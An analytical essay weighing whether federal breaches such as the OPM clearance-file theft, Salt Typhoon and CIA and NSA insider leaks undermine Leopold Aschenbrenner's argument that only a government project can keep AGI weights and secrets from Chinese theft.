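# Federal Cybersecurity Failures as an Objection to Aschenbrenner's Government AGI Project

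## Why Aschenbrenner thinks only a government project can protect AGI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued that no private company could keep Chinese intelligence from stealing the most powerful AI, and that the US government would have to lead the work. A common objection is that the government has lost its own secrets to China, including the security-clearance files that hackers took from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency that keeps federal personnel records. The dispute is over whether a government project or a private company would lose fewer secrets to the same attacker.

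Aschenbrenner set out his views in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published online about two months after OpenAI fired him (Fortune, 2025). He had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He now runs an investment fund with the same name as the essays (Stanciuc, 2026). The essays concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive by about 2027, with superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, soon after.

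Aschenbrenner calls the government effort The Project. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicted that Washington would start one by 2027 or 2028, once officials saw that AI would decide military competition. He wrote that it "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization" and thought it more likely to resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The big cloud companies, the frontier labs (the private companies that develop the most capable AI models) and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He noted that this would give private firms a much larger role than they have in nuclear weapons, where no company may possess a finished bomb.

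Aschenbrenner's main claim, which he called descriptive, is that The Project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. He also argued that it is necessary, partly because of the need for an accountable chain of command and for a government that can get rival labs to slow down when safety requires it. Those reasons could hold even if he is wrong about security. But he also wrote that, in some sense, "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project", and the record of federal breaches threatens that claim.

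### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called its weights. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computers can run the model. Labs also hold algorithmic secrets, the unpublished research methods that let them build better models.

Aschenbrenner thought the secrets were the more urgent problem in 2024, partly because of how fast algorithms were improving. He put progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, which means that each year a lab needs roughly a third as much computing power to get the same result (10 to the power 0.5 is about 3.2). At that rate, two years of secret methods give a lab the same advantage as a cluster of chips ten times larger, and four years the same as one a hundred times larger. He guessed that US export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, an increase that a single year's leaked methods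 would cancel. His rate is close to a published estimate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a halving of the computing power needed about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year.

It is less certain that secrecy would preserve such a lead. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview released with the essays, Dwarkesh Patel asked why Chinese researchers would not find the next big idea themselves if it fits on the back of a napkin. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time. Aschenbrenner had no general answer but offered a precedent. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld measurements showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, turned to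 heavy water and fell far behind. One episode can't show how often secrecy works so well, though Aschenbrenner needs it to gain only a year or two, which he thinks would be decisive.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights work at once, whereas a stolen method helps only someone with the computers, data and engineers to use it. In 2024, Aschenbrenner was not very worried about China stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, because it was not powerful enough to matter. He most fears a later theft, when a lab has a model that can do AI research by itself and is about to put it to full use. A thief could run many copies of that model and have them design better AI, which would design better AI in turn. Aschenbrenner calls this feedback an intelligence explosion, and China could start one even if its labs had been far behind before the theft.

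The United States would then lose its lead and the time it needs to make superintelligence safe. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years might let the US project pause for six months to work on safety, but with a lead of one or two months, neither side would dare to pause. He also thinks the defenses would take years to build, so a lab that began too late would have to choose between continuing, knowing that China would get the result, and waiting while its lead ran out.

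### The scale of the attacker

How hard all this is to protect depends on who is trying to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which Aschenbrenner called the best public resource on the subject, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
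| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure behind them |
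| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the attacks listed for that level, but is less confident about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that getting there would probably take help from the national security community. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were around SL2 to SL3.

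*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said a national project would need SL5, the top security level, only if it were critical to keep out a state's top-priority operation. Aschenbrenner assumes that keeping out such an operation is critical.

### The argument and its premises

His case for government protection runs roughly as follows.

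1. China's intelligence services will eventually make the theft of AGI their top priority.
2. A private company probably cannot hold out against an attack on that scale.
3. Only the state can vet staff intrusively, threaten leakers with prison, defend data centers by force and draw on the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own.
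4. So AGI will be safe from theft only if the state is closely involved, in effect through The Project.

The premise about China was a forecast. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought Chinese leaders did not yet grasp how valuable AGI would be. Once they did, he expected them to commit billions of dollars, thousands of people and perhaps special forces, an effort at the SL5 level or somewhat beyond it. As a sign of what was already happening, he cited a Google employee whom US prosecutors had charged with stealing AI code. According to the indictment, the man pasted the code into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. This is an example of insider threat, the risk that someone with authorized access steals, leaks or sabotages. The case reflects badly on monitoring at Google, which Aschenbrenner thought was the best defended of the labs,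 but it isn't evidence about a state's most serious effort.

Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the New Yorker writer Stephen Witt, who lists Chinese spies' targeting of AI companies among the essays' predictions that have come true. This confirms only part of the forecast, because spies can target AI companies without making theft the top priority.

To argue that companies can't protect AGI, Aschenbrenner relied mostly on what hackers, many of them working for states, have done to other targets. Russian hackers stole the emails of Microsoft executives. Others have modified Google's source code, taken over iPhones with nothing but a phone number, and got inside an atomic weapons program whose computers had no connection to outside networks. But his list also includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. These examples are good evidence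 that intelligence services beat defenders of all kinds, but they don't by themselves show that companies are less secure than governments.

Aschenbrenner wrote that companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage, and he pointed to trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep secrets that someone could give away in an hour's conversation. In his view, AI labs don't try as hard, partly because a lab that adopts a precaution that slows research by 10 percent falls behind rivals that skip it. Regulation might address that problem by making every lab take the same precautions. His conclusion that only a government project can protect AGI depends on the stronger claim that even a willing company would fail against an all-out attack.

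Only the state can imprison leakers, but it could share some of its other advantages with a private lab. The NSA could lend its expertise, and soldiers could guard a building that the government does not own. Aschenbrenner sometimes calls for a government project and sometimes for "extensive cooperation from the US intelligence community". He told Patel that "at the very least" the intelligence agencies would have to run the labs' security. His premises support that minimum more directly than they support a merged national lab.

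### The anonymous estimate

The argument's closest thing to a measurement is an estimate from someone Aschenbrenner describes only as a high-level security expert working in the field. The expert estimated that China would probably still be able to steal the AGI weights after a complete private crash program if it made the theft its first priority, and that getting the probability down to single digits would take, "more or less, a government project".

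If "probably" means more than half, the expert thinks a government project would cut the risk at least fivefold. That would be a very strong argument for The Project, but Aschenbrenner offers very little support for it. He doesn't name the expert, explain how the expert reached the estimate, or give a period over which the theft might happen. "More or less" also leaves unclear how much government involvement the estimate assumes. A reader can't tell whether the expert knows classified facts or only has a strong hunch.

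RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and reported where they disagreed. The experts agreed fairly well about SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, their opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An expert with the first view would see no need for The Project on security grounds, and one with the second would expect it to fail. The anonymous estimate is therefore one opinion on a question that divides experts sharply. It is reasonable evidence that some well-placed people agreed with Aschenbrenner in 2024, but I would not rely on it for the fivefold difference.

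### What the protection would consist of

Aschenbrenner said he could not give a full account of the necessary measures, having never worked behind a security clearance. His sketch includes:

- data centers behind an air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks, with guards and fortifications like those of the most secure military bases;
- the same protection for inference clusters, the machines that run finished models, as for the machines that train them;
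- research staff working in a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), a sealed and guarded space for handling highly classified material;
- security clearances, constant monitoring, limits on staff members' freedom to leave, and strict division of information among them;
- close scrutiny of the whole hardware supply chain, and encryption built into the chips;
- sign-off by several people before anyone runs code;
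- constant trial attacks by the NSA or a similar body.

Aschenbrenner worried that people would neglect the inference clusters. They will probably be much larger than the training clusters, and during an intelligence explosion a lab would want to run its automated researchers on them, so they give attackers many more systems, people and places to target. They are also the hardest part to isolate, because customers reach commercial models over the internet. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. A government project would face the same technical problem if it served the public, but it could choose not to.

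Putting all the researchers in a SCIF goes further than Nevo thinks necessary to protect weights. He said that most work in a lab doesn't require direct access to the full model and that SL5 rules would apply only to small groups. But Aschenbrenner's 2024 sketch now looks less extreme as a way to protect algorithmic secrets. In the 2026 report, which Nevo co-wrote, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a top level of protection for these secrets that confines all work on them to approved secure sites, bans remote work, restricts travel and provides living quarters on site. They add that some of the measures at the higher levels may not be achievable without government help.

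Requiring security clearances might leave a well-guarded project short of talent if many researchers could not get them. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, and background checks can take months or years.

### A claim about two defenders

Aschenbrenner anticipated the objection. He conceded that the government "does not have a perfect track record on security" but argued that only it has the infrastructure and skill to protect secrets on which national defense depends. When Patel doubted that nationalizing the work would keep China out, Aschenbrenner replied, "The government's the only one who does this stuff." Long experience doesn't guarantee success, and he didn't say in either answer how often the government succeeds.

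Aschenbrenner's argument requires only that the government protect the weights better than a private lab would when China tries its hardest to steal them. On the anonymous expert's figures, the lab would probably lose the weights and the government project would lose them less than one time in ten. A breach at a federal agency shows that the government's risk is above zero, which Aschenbrenner already grants. To defeat his argument, a critic has to show that the government's risk is about as high as the lab's, or that the gap is too small to justify The Project's costs. The critic also has to explain why a breach of an ordinary agency network is good evidence about The Project, which would use classified networks and facilities that the government approves for national security secrets and keeps separate from its other systems.

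## The objection from the OPM breach and Salt Typhoon

In the June 2024 podcast interview, Aschenbrenner said that private labs would never be secure enough to keep superintelligence from China, Russia and North Korea. Patel answered that this assumes a nationalized project would have the secrets "nailed down". He wasn't sure why anyone should expect that, particularly once Chinese leaders understood what the technology was worth. Aschenbrenner's entire reply was that only the government does this kind of work. Two minutes later, Patel asked whether a government project would also have rogue employees. Aschenbrenner said that the government "has actual decades of experience" and deals with nuclear weapons, then moved on to checks and balances.

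Patel did not mention a particular breach. The standard examples are the OPM theft, which became public in 2015, and Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies. Salt Typhoon was first reported in October 2024, four months after the interview, so neither man could have had it in mind.

The strong form of the objection is that a government project would be less secure than the labs. Patel's weaker form is that there is no evidence it would be more secure. It is fair to ask Aschenbrenner for such evidence, since he wrote that security alone is enough to make the project necessary.

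### How OPM lost the clearance files

OPM managed background checks for most federal agencies, so its network held what millions of people had disclosed to get a security clearance. Hackers had entered that network by July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), a summary of its year-long investigation. Investigators inferred the date from malware they found in 2015.

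OPM learned of the breach in March 2014, when the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team passed on a third party's report that data was leaving the network. OPM watched for two months to gather intelligence instead of expelling the hacker at once. During that time the hacker copied documents about the systems that held the background checks. Someone who worked on the response told the committee that the documents may have contained account and machine names for those systems.

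According to a summary of the committee's 241-page report by the security news site Krebs on Security (2016), a second hacker logged in on May 7 with credentials that belonged to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations, and installed a back door. OPM didn't notice while it was still watching the first hacker. When the first hacker began to put keystroke-recording software on database administrators' computers, officials were alarmed enough to expel that hacker on May 27, in an operation they called the Big Bang. They believed they had cleared the network.

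The second hacker copied the background investigation files in July and August. In July, OPM responded to press reports about the earlier theft by saying that the hackers had taken no personal information. In December the intruder copied 4.2 million personnel records from an Interior Department data center, and the following March took fingerprints. In April 2015, a contractor on OPM's security team raised the alarm about traffic to opmsecurity.org, which someone had registered a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's name in the comics. OPM then discovered the intrusion.

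The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that OPM could have prevented the breach. Federal agencies were supposed to require a second proof of identity besides a password when staff logged in remotely. OPM began doing so only in early 2015, and the committee thought that doing so earlier would have cut off the intruder's access. The committee also blamed OPM's leaders for ignoring repeated recommendations from the agency's own inspector general. The Intercept (2016) reported that OPM spent less on cybersecurity than nearly all other federal agencies.

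Republican staff wrote the report under a Democratic president, so its harsher judgments are worth checking. But the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, gave much the same account in its *Cyber Aware Case Study* and also concluded that a second proof of identity would have stopped the intruder's continued access. ODNI put the losses at 21.5 million people's background investigations, 5.6 million of those people's fingerprints and the 4.2 million personnel files. The losses may have been larger, because OPM kept such poor records of activity on its network that the country "will never know with complete certainty" which documents the hackers took, according to the House report as quoted in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

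### What clearance files are worth to an enemy

The files recorded whether applicants had used illegal drugs, sought help for a mental health condition or run up gambling debts. They also covered spouses and the people applicants lived with. Investigators collect such facts to find out whether a foreign government could pressure an applicant, so a foreign government that steals the files learns what the investigators found.

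The security expert Bruce Schneier described how a foreign intelligence service would use such records in his June 2025 *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*, published on Schneier on Security. The service can threaten to expose a secret, or look for someone short of money who might take a bribe. If its target is too careful, it can approach a relative, friend or assistant instead. Schneier's main subject was a newer danger, the pooling of many agencies' data, but he cited the OPM theft as a case in which China suddenly obtained detailed dossiers on people in sensitive jobs.

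OPM's failure to protect its files put CIA officers at risk, even though the CIA ran its own background checks and kept the results from OPM. CIA officers in Beijing were posing as State Department employees, and China could compare the embassy's staff with the stolen records to see who was missing. The CIA withdrew a number of officers from the embassy, according to a Washington Post report cited by Krebs on Security.

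That is an uncomfortable precedent for The Project, which would rely on security clearances to keep out spies. The stolen files probably contain little about today's AI researchers, most of whom had no reason to apply for a clearance before 2015, but may contain a good deal about the older intelligence officers and security staff who would guard the researchers. Michael Hayden, who led both the CIA and the NSA, said the data would stay useful to China until the people in it "age off".

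New recruits would have to hand over the same kind of information, and the government still loses personnel data. Sherman wrote in *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster* (2026) that hackers had stolen the data of thousands of FBI employees, including new hires and people in sensitive roles. DiMolfetta reported in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* (2026) that some of these employees work on China, Russia or electronic surveillance. ShinyHunters, a criminal hacking group, claimed responsibility. If the claim is true, the FBI failed to stop an attacker far weaker than Chinese intelligence.

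A private lab's staff would also be exposed to this sort of targeting. *Data-Broke* (Wilde 2025) argues that a foreign intelligence service has little need to steal personal information when it can buy so much of it from data brokers. The personal and location data they sell on Americans could reveal an AI researcher's habits as easily as an intelligence officer's. But a clearance file is more dangerous because it gathers the most damaging facts about a person in one place.

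### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who work for the Chinese state. In October 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and civilian agencies defend their networks, announced that Chinese hackers had broken into commercial telecommunications systems. The FBI had identified the activity, and the two agencies had then warned the companies.

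On November 13 the FBI and CISA added that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some of the information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher (2026)) reports that the hackers breached at least nine major providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted Donald Trump's phone while he was running for president. Senator Ben Ray Luján said at a hearing that it was probably the largest telecommunications hack in US history (Insurance Journal (2024)).

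The court-ordered requests matter because someone who can read the wiretap systems that federal law requires phone companies to build may learn which Chinese agents the FBI is watching. Published accounts differ on how far the hackers got. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* said only that they may have targeted those systems. Later that year the New Lines Institute's *2024*, a think tank's study of the campaign, treated the breach of the systems as established and added that the hackers could have seen lists of surveillance targets. It also reported that the hackers had been in the carriers' networks since at least mid-2023, more than a year before the public heard of them, and had taken data from over a million users.

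The New Lines Institute attributes the break-ins partly to flaws in widely used software that had been publicly known since 2021, and infers that the carriers had not installed all the fixes. If so, the carriers, like OPM, left known weaknesses unfixed for years.

The US government had its own warning in June 2022, when a report commissioned by CISA concluded that attackers could readily compromise US phone networks "from anywhere in the world". Gallagher found that CISA kept the report from the public for four years despite pressure from Congress. Senator Ron Wyden says that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. He may be overestimating the report's value. One weakness it described was in SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange information. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not used SS7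 to break in, though one said it had helped with some early reconnaissance. Mandatory standards might still have helped if they had covered the flaws the hackers used.

Federal oversight was weak in other ways. It was only after the hack that the Federal Communications Commission proposed a ruling clarifying that carriers must secure their networks against unlawful interception, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The Trump administration then shut down the review board investigating the hack, and CISA lost nearly a third of its workforce. Leiserson (2025) argued in *Congressional Oversight on Salt Typhoon* that Congress had also missed opportunities to investigate.

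The hackers may not be gone. The New Lines Institute described the campaign as continuing nearly a year after investigators had identified it. In August 2026 a bipartisan House report found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data center space and network links in the United States, despite the government's efforts to push them out. One of their networks lay on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, as DiMolfetta reported in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*, also notes that the House investigators tied these footholds to the hack. Their finding shows that the government had not removed equipment and connections it considered dangerous, though it doesn't prove that the hackers are still inside American phone companies.

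### Attacks on the government's own networks since 2025

Two recent cases concern federal systems more directly. In August 2026 the FBI disabled hacking tools that a China-linked group had used to target the networks of NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the Justice and Energy departments, among others (DiMolfetta, *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies*, 2026). TechRadar's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* went further and reported that several agencies had been breached.

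On December 4, 2026, The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had most likely used an AI hacking tool to break into several government systems. These included "sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI", according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). The hackers also got into Agriculture Department systems, and their AI tool was open source, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). EconoTimes' *Report Says Chinese-Linked Hackers Likely Targeted U.S. Government Networks* (2026) noted that the significance of the breaches was still unclear. A sensitive network is not necessarily classified, so it is too early to treat this as a failure of the kind of system The Project would use. But the report undermines one explanation of the OPM theft, that only backwater agencies get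 hacked.

Schneier's testimony adds the risk that the government's own staff will remove security protections. In early 2025 staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, gained access to data at many agencies, including OPM. Schneier said that they removed access controls and activity logs, and that some of them had skipped the usual background checks. At the National Labor Relations Board, someone with a Russian internet address tried almost at once to log in with the DOGE staff's correct usernames and passwords, but the system blocked the attempts. Schneier had also given evidence for the unions that were suing OPM, so he was not a neutral observer. Still, what he describes could happen to The Project, because the president's appointees could choose to drop its protections. A lab's chief executive could drop precautions too, but a government could forbid that by law.

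### What the breaches are evidence of

OPM's network was an unclassified civilian personnel system at an agency that neglected security even by federal standards, so the breach is a poor guide to how well the government protects what it guards most closely. But security also requires recognizing what needs protecting. Joel Brenner, a former NSA lawyer, called the OPM data "crown jewel material" for a foreign intelligence service, and the government had left it for years with an agency that ignored its own inspector general.

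The Project could repeat that mistake wherever one organization depends on another's security. The OPM hackers used a contractor's credentials and took some of the records from another department's data center. In the Salt Typhoon case, private companies ran wiretap systems that federal law required, and regulators scrutinized those systems less than the ones that serve customers. As a joint venture, The Project would have many such dependencies, and strong protection at the central site would not make up for a careless contractor with access to it.

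A supporter of The Project could reasonably cite Salt Typhoon as a reason for the state to take charge of AGI rather than leave it to private companies. The main victims were private companies, some of them very large, and the FBI had to tell them about the hackers. The government failed mainly in supervising them, since it knew that phone networks were vulnerable and let their owners decide what to do about it. But phone companies aren't AI labs, and their old, sprawling networks are harder to defend than a single data center.

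In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner himself lists the OPM theft among state hackers' successes. He concludes that the labs are in danger, and a critic can use the same theft to conclude that the government is too. Both can be right, and the theft doesn't show whether the labs or the government are in more danger.

The OPM breach is also a weaker example of the attackers' power than Aschenbrenner suggests. The second hacker got in with a contractor's login, which an ordinary precaution would have prevented. The House committee's staff called the breach "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of 'Cyber Hygiene' Led to OPM Hack*. This makes the government look worse than Aschenbrenner's use of the case implies, because OPM failed to stop an attack well short of China's best effort. But a better-run agency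 might have kept the files, and Aschenbrenner can reply that The Project would be one.

These breaches don't establish the strong form of the objection, that a government project would be less secure than the labs. That would require knowing how often China succeeds against each kind of defender when it tries equally hard. Lists of breaches leave out failed attacks and undiscovered thefts, so they can't be used to work out those rates. They may also make the government look worse than it is, because federal agencies have to report major incidents to Congress, while a lab can't report a theft it hasn't noticed.

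The OPM theft is also weak evidence about the government's best-guarded systems. A government that protected its classified networks very well and its civilian ones badly would have lost the OPM files just as easily as one that protected everything badly. The theft should make us somewhat more worried that the problem is general, since poor management at one agency may reflect habits that others share, but it can't justify confidence that The Project would be less secure than a private lab.

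The weak form of the objection still holds because Aschenbrenner's reply to Patel treated the government as a single experienced defender. The government includes both the CIA, which kept its own clearance files, and OPM, which lost those it held for other agencies. Decades of practice at some agencies don't show how well a new project would perform, especially one that had to hire from private labs and share work with cloud companies. To answer Patel, Aschenbrenner would need evidence that the agencies and facilities he has in mind keep secrets from China more reliably than a well-defended company could. Without it, the claim that security alone makes The Project necessary rests largely on the anonymous expert's estimate.

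## The reply that classified systems are a different case

OPM kept its files on an ordinary agency network, and Aschenbrenner does not propose to keep AGI on one. In *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the labs' secrets deserve "treatment on par with B-21 bomber or Columbia-class submarine blueprints". (The B-21 is the Air Force's new stealth bomber, and Columbia-class submarines will carry nuclear missiles.) On this view, critics should compare the project with the places that hold weapon designs rather than with OPM. Those places have armed guards, sealed rooms, vetted staff and their own networks.

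Most of this reply comes from Aschenbrenner. He made the comparison with bombers and submarines, listed the safeguards, and told Patel that the government has decades of experience and deals with nuclear weapons. The last step, that we can learn little from the OPM theft because the network was unclassified, is an inference from what he wrote.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar case in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He calls for audited data centers and security-cleared staff at labs with the most dangerous models, and points out that the country already protects nuclear facilities and cyberweapons this carefully. Cyberweapons are a poor example, since both the NSA and the CIA have lost control of theirs. Arnold shares Aschenbrenner's confidence in classified security but doubts that a full Manhattan-style program is necessary.

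### What the safeguards would have done at OPM

The OPM hackers logged in remotely with a contractor's password, stayed for months and copied files in bulk. The safeguards on classified systems would have hindered them at nearly every step.

| Safeguard | How it works | Effect on a breach like OPM's |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The network has no connection to the outside | A stolen password is useless from abroad, and malware can't send files out over the internet |
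| SCIF | Guards control entry, and staff leave phones, cameras and drives outside | The hackers need a person in the building, who then has trouble carrying out a copy |
| Compartments | Each person can reach only the material for their own job | One contractor's account opens some of the files instead of millions of them |
| Clearance | Investigators check people before they get access | Little, because the hackers were outsiders using someone else's login |
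| Two-person sign-off | A second authorized person approves any risky action | One stolen account can't approve a bulk copy |
| Monitoring of staff | Software and security officers look for unusual behavior | Someone may notice the copying in days instead of months |

So the reply is correct about OPM, but that gives little support to Aschenbrenner's proposal. Requiring a second proof of identity at login would probably also have cut off the intruder, and any private lab can do that. The case for The Project requires classified facilities to do well against attackers who would get past a well-run company.

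Such attackers would also change their methods, because an air gap and a guarded building make it much harder to steal files remotely from China. An intelligence service would try to recruit someone who works inside or get a device carried in. The most important defenses would then be clearances and monitoring, which matter least in the OPM case.

### Insiders

The Manhattan Project, the usual model for a government AGI effort, had spies despite its tight security. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, was a remote site with tall fences and armed guards. AI Frontiers reports that the FBI vetted all of the project's nearly 129,000 workers, and that security staff closely watched communications between Los Alamos and the outside world. At least four people at Los Alamos still gave secrets to the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, according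 to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021).

Fuchs did the most obvious harm. He worked on the implosion design for the plutonium bomb and passed the Soviets detailed notes about it. Hall passed information about the same bomb in 1944 and 1945, and prosecutors never charged him. In the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says that the Soviets would have built a bomb eventually, but that espionage let them avoid approaches that had failed for the Americans and finish much faster and more cheaply. Aschenbrenner fears something very close to this from the theft of algorithmic secrets. He cites the bomb effort as a success for secrecy because Germany never learned that graphite would work, but the same effort failed to keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union.

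Compartments would not have stopped Fuchs, a senior scientist in the theoretical division who needed the information for his job. He also came to the project with the British Mission. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he would bring Britain and other allies into the AGI effort, so its security would depend partly on how well those allies vet their own people.

Modern cases are also worrying. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. He then gave documents to journalists. Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after the leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency "had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats". The NSA began to treat every employee as a possible risk. It required two authorized people to approve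 decisions about sensitive data, had security staff monitor employees for abnormal behavior, and had independent auditors look for broken rules.

Auditors from the Inspector General's office checked some of this work in the first half of 2016. The NSA had drawn up 40 measures after Snowden and had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 were complete. The auditors examined seven they considered especially important and judged that the NSA had fully implemented two, partly implemented two, and failed on the other three. They saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The NSA said it had reduced the number of users with special privileges, but it couldn't document the original number because officials had recorded it in a spreadsheet they no longer had. The number of people allowed to move data on removable drives had increased.

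The NSA answered that it had hurried because the danger was urgent, and called its progress "a good news story". Neuberger's account and the audit are compatible, since an agency can adopt sensible rules and take years to apply them. The audit is also ten years old, and the NSA may have finished applying the rules since. It counts in the government's favor that Congress could order such an audit and that outsiders could eventually read about it, though Government Executive (2017) reported that the public got only a redacted version, after a Freedom of Information Act request.

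In the spring of 2016, while the auditors were still at work, a CIA employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, including the agency's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) described it as the largest data loss in the agency's history. The tools were on a software development network where users shared administrators' passwords and there were no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA had not divided most of its sensitive cyberweapons into compartments. The agency did not discover the theft until WikiLeaks announced it in March 2017.

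This may be the best available comparison for The Project, better than a submarine blueprint. The CIA unit was a group of programmers under pressure to build powerful software quickly, with a shared code repository and an internal site for collaboration. Its network met all the agency's security requirements at the time. The task force blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". Aschenbrenner says much the same about the AI labs. Moving a few hundred AI researchers to a secure site would not by itself change how they like to work.

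Jack Teixeira was a much more junior insider who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard and had a top secret clearance. From 2022 until the FBI arrested him in April 2023, he shared classified intelligence, including assessments of the war in Ukraine, with people on the chat service Discord. He first typed it out and later posted photographs of printed pages. Air Force investigators found that some of his supervisors had known he was looking at intelligence he didn't need and had not reported everything they knew.

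The public record of classified work looks worst on rogue employees, the threat that Aschenbrenner's appeal to experience was about. Snowden, the CIA employee and Teixeira all stole classified material despite the risk of long prison sentences, and none of them needed a foreign intelligence service to plan the theft. China could choose its recruit carefully, pay well and threaten the recruit's family.

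Private labs also face insider theft, and they have fewer tools to deal with it. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, noted in testimony to the House intelligence committee that a jury convicted the Google engineer in the AI theft case this January, over more than 2,000 pages of confidential information. The insider cases weaken the idea that government experience has solved the problem, but they don't show that a lab would do better.

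### Crossing an air gap

The clearest intrusion from outside happened in 2008, when someone put an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malicious code spread through the networks of Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region. William Lynn (2010), then deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, that it reached classified as well as unclassified systems, and that it could have sent data to servers under foreign control. He didn't say that any classified file had left those systems. In a talk summarized by CHDS, a homeland security center at the Naval Postgraduate School, he said that until the intrusion "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

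Some of the troops who fought the infection doubted that spies were behind it. The code was a variant of a fairly harmless worm that was already three years old, according to Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*. If they were right, an old worm got into classified networks without anyone aiming it at them, so the case is evidence about the Pentagon's security more than about foreign intelligence services.

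Aschenbrenner accepts that air gaps can fail. His list of hacking successes includes an attack on an air-gapped weapons program, and he confirmed to Patel that he meant Stuxnet. This computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and probably got in on a removable drive. The example is awkward for his view that a government project is the answer, because the defender was a government guarding one of its most important secrets.

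But Stuxnet only had to get in and break machinery. A thief who wants model weights also has to get a very large file out, which an air gap makes much harder. The CIA theft offers some evidence for this. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks had not obtained the folder of finished tools, partly because the folder was better protected and partly because it held several terabytes. The largest model weights are about that size, according to AI Frontiers. An air gap would protect algorithmic secrets less well, since a researcher can memorize them.

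The NSA's loss of its own hacking tools is harder to categorize. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016, and the public still doesn't know whether an insider took them or a hacker found them somewhere outside the agency. Nextgov's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* mentions a trail to Russian sources. Criminals and states used some of the published tools in attacks around the world in 2017.

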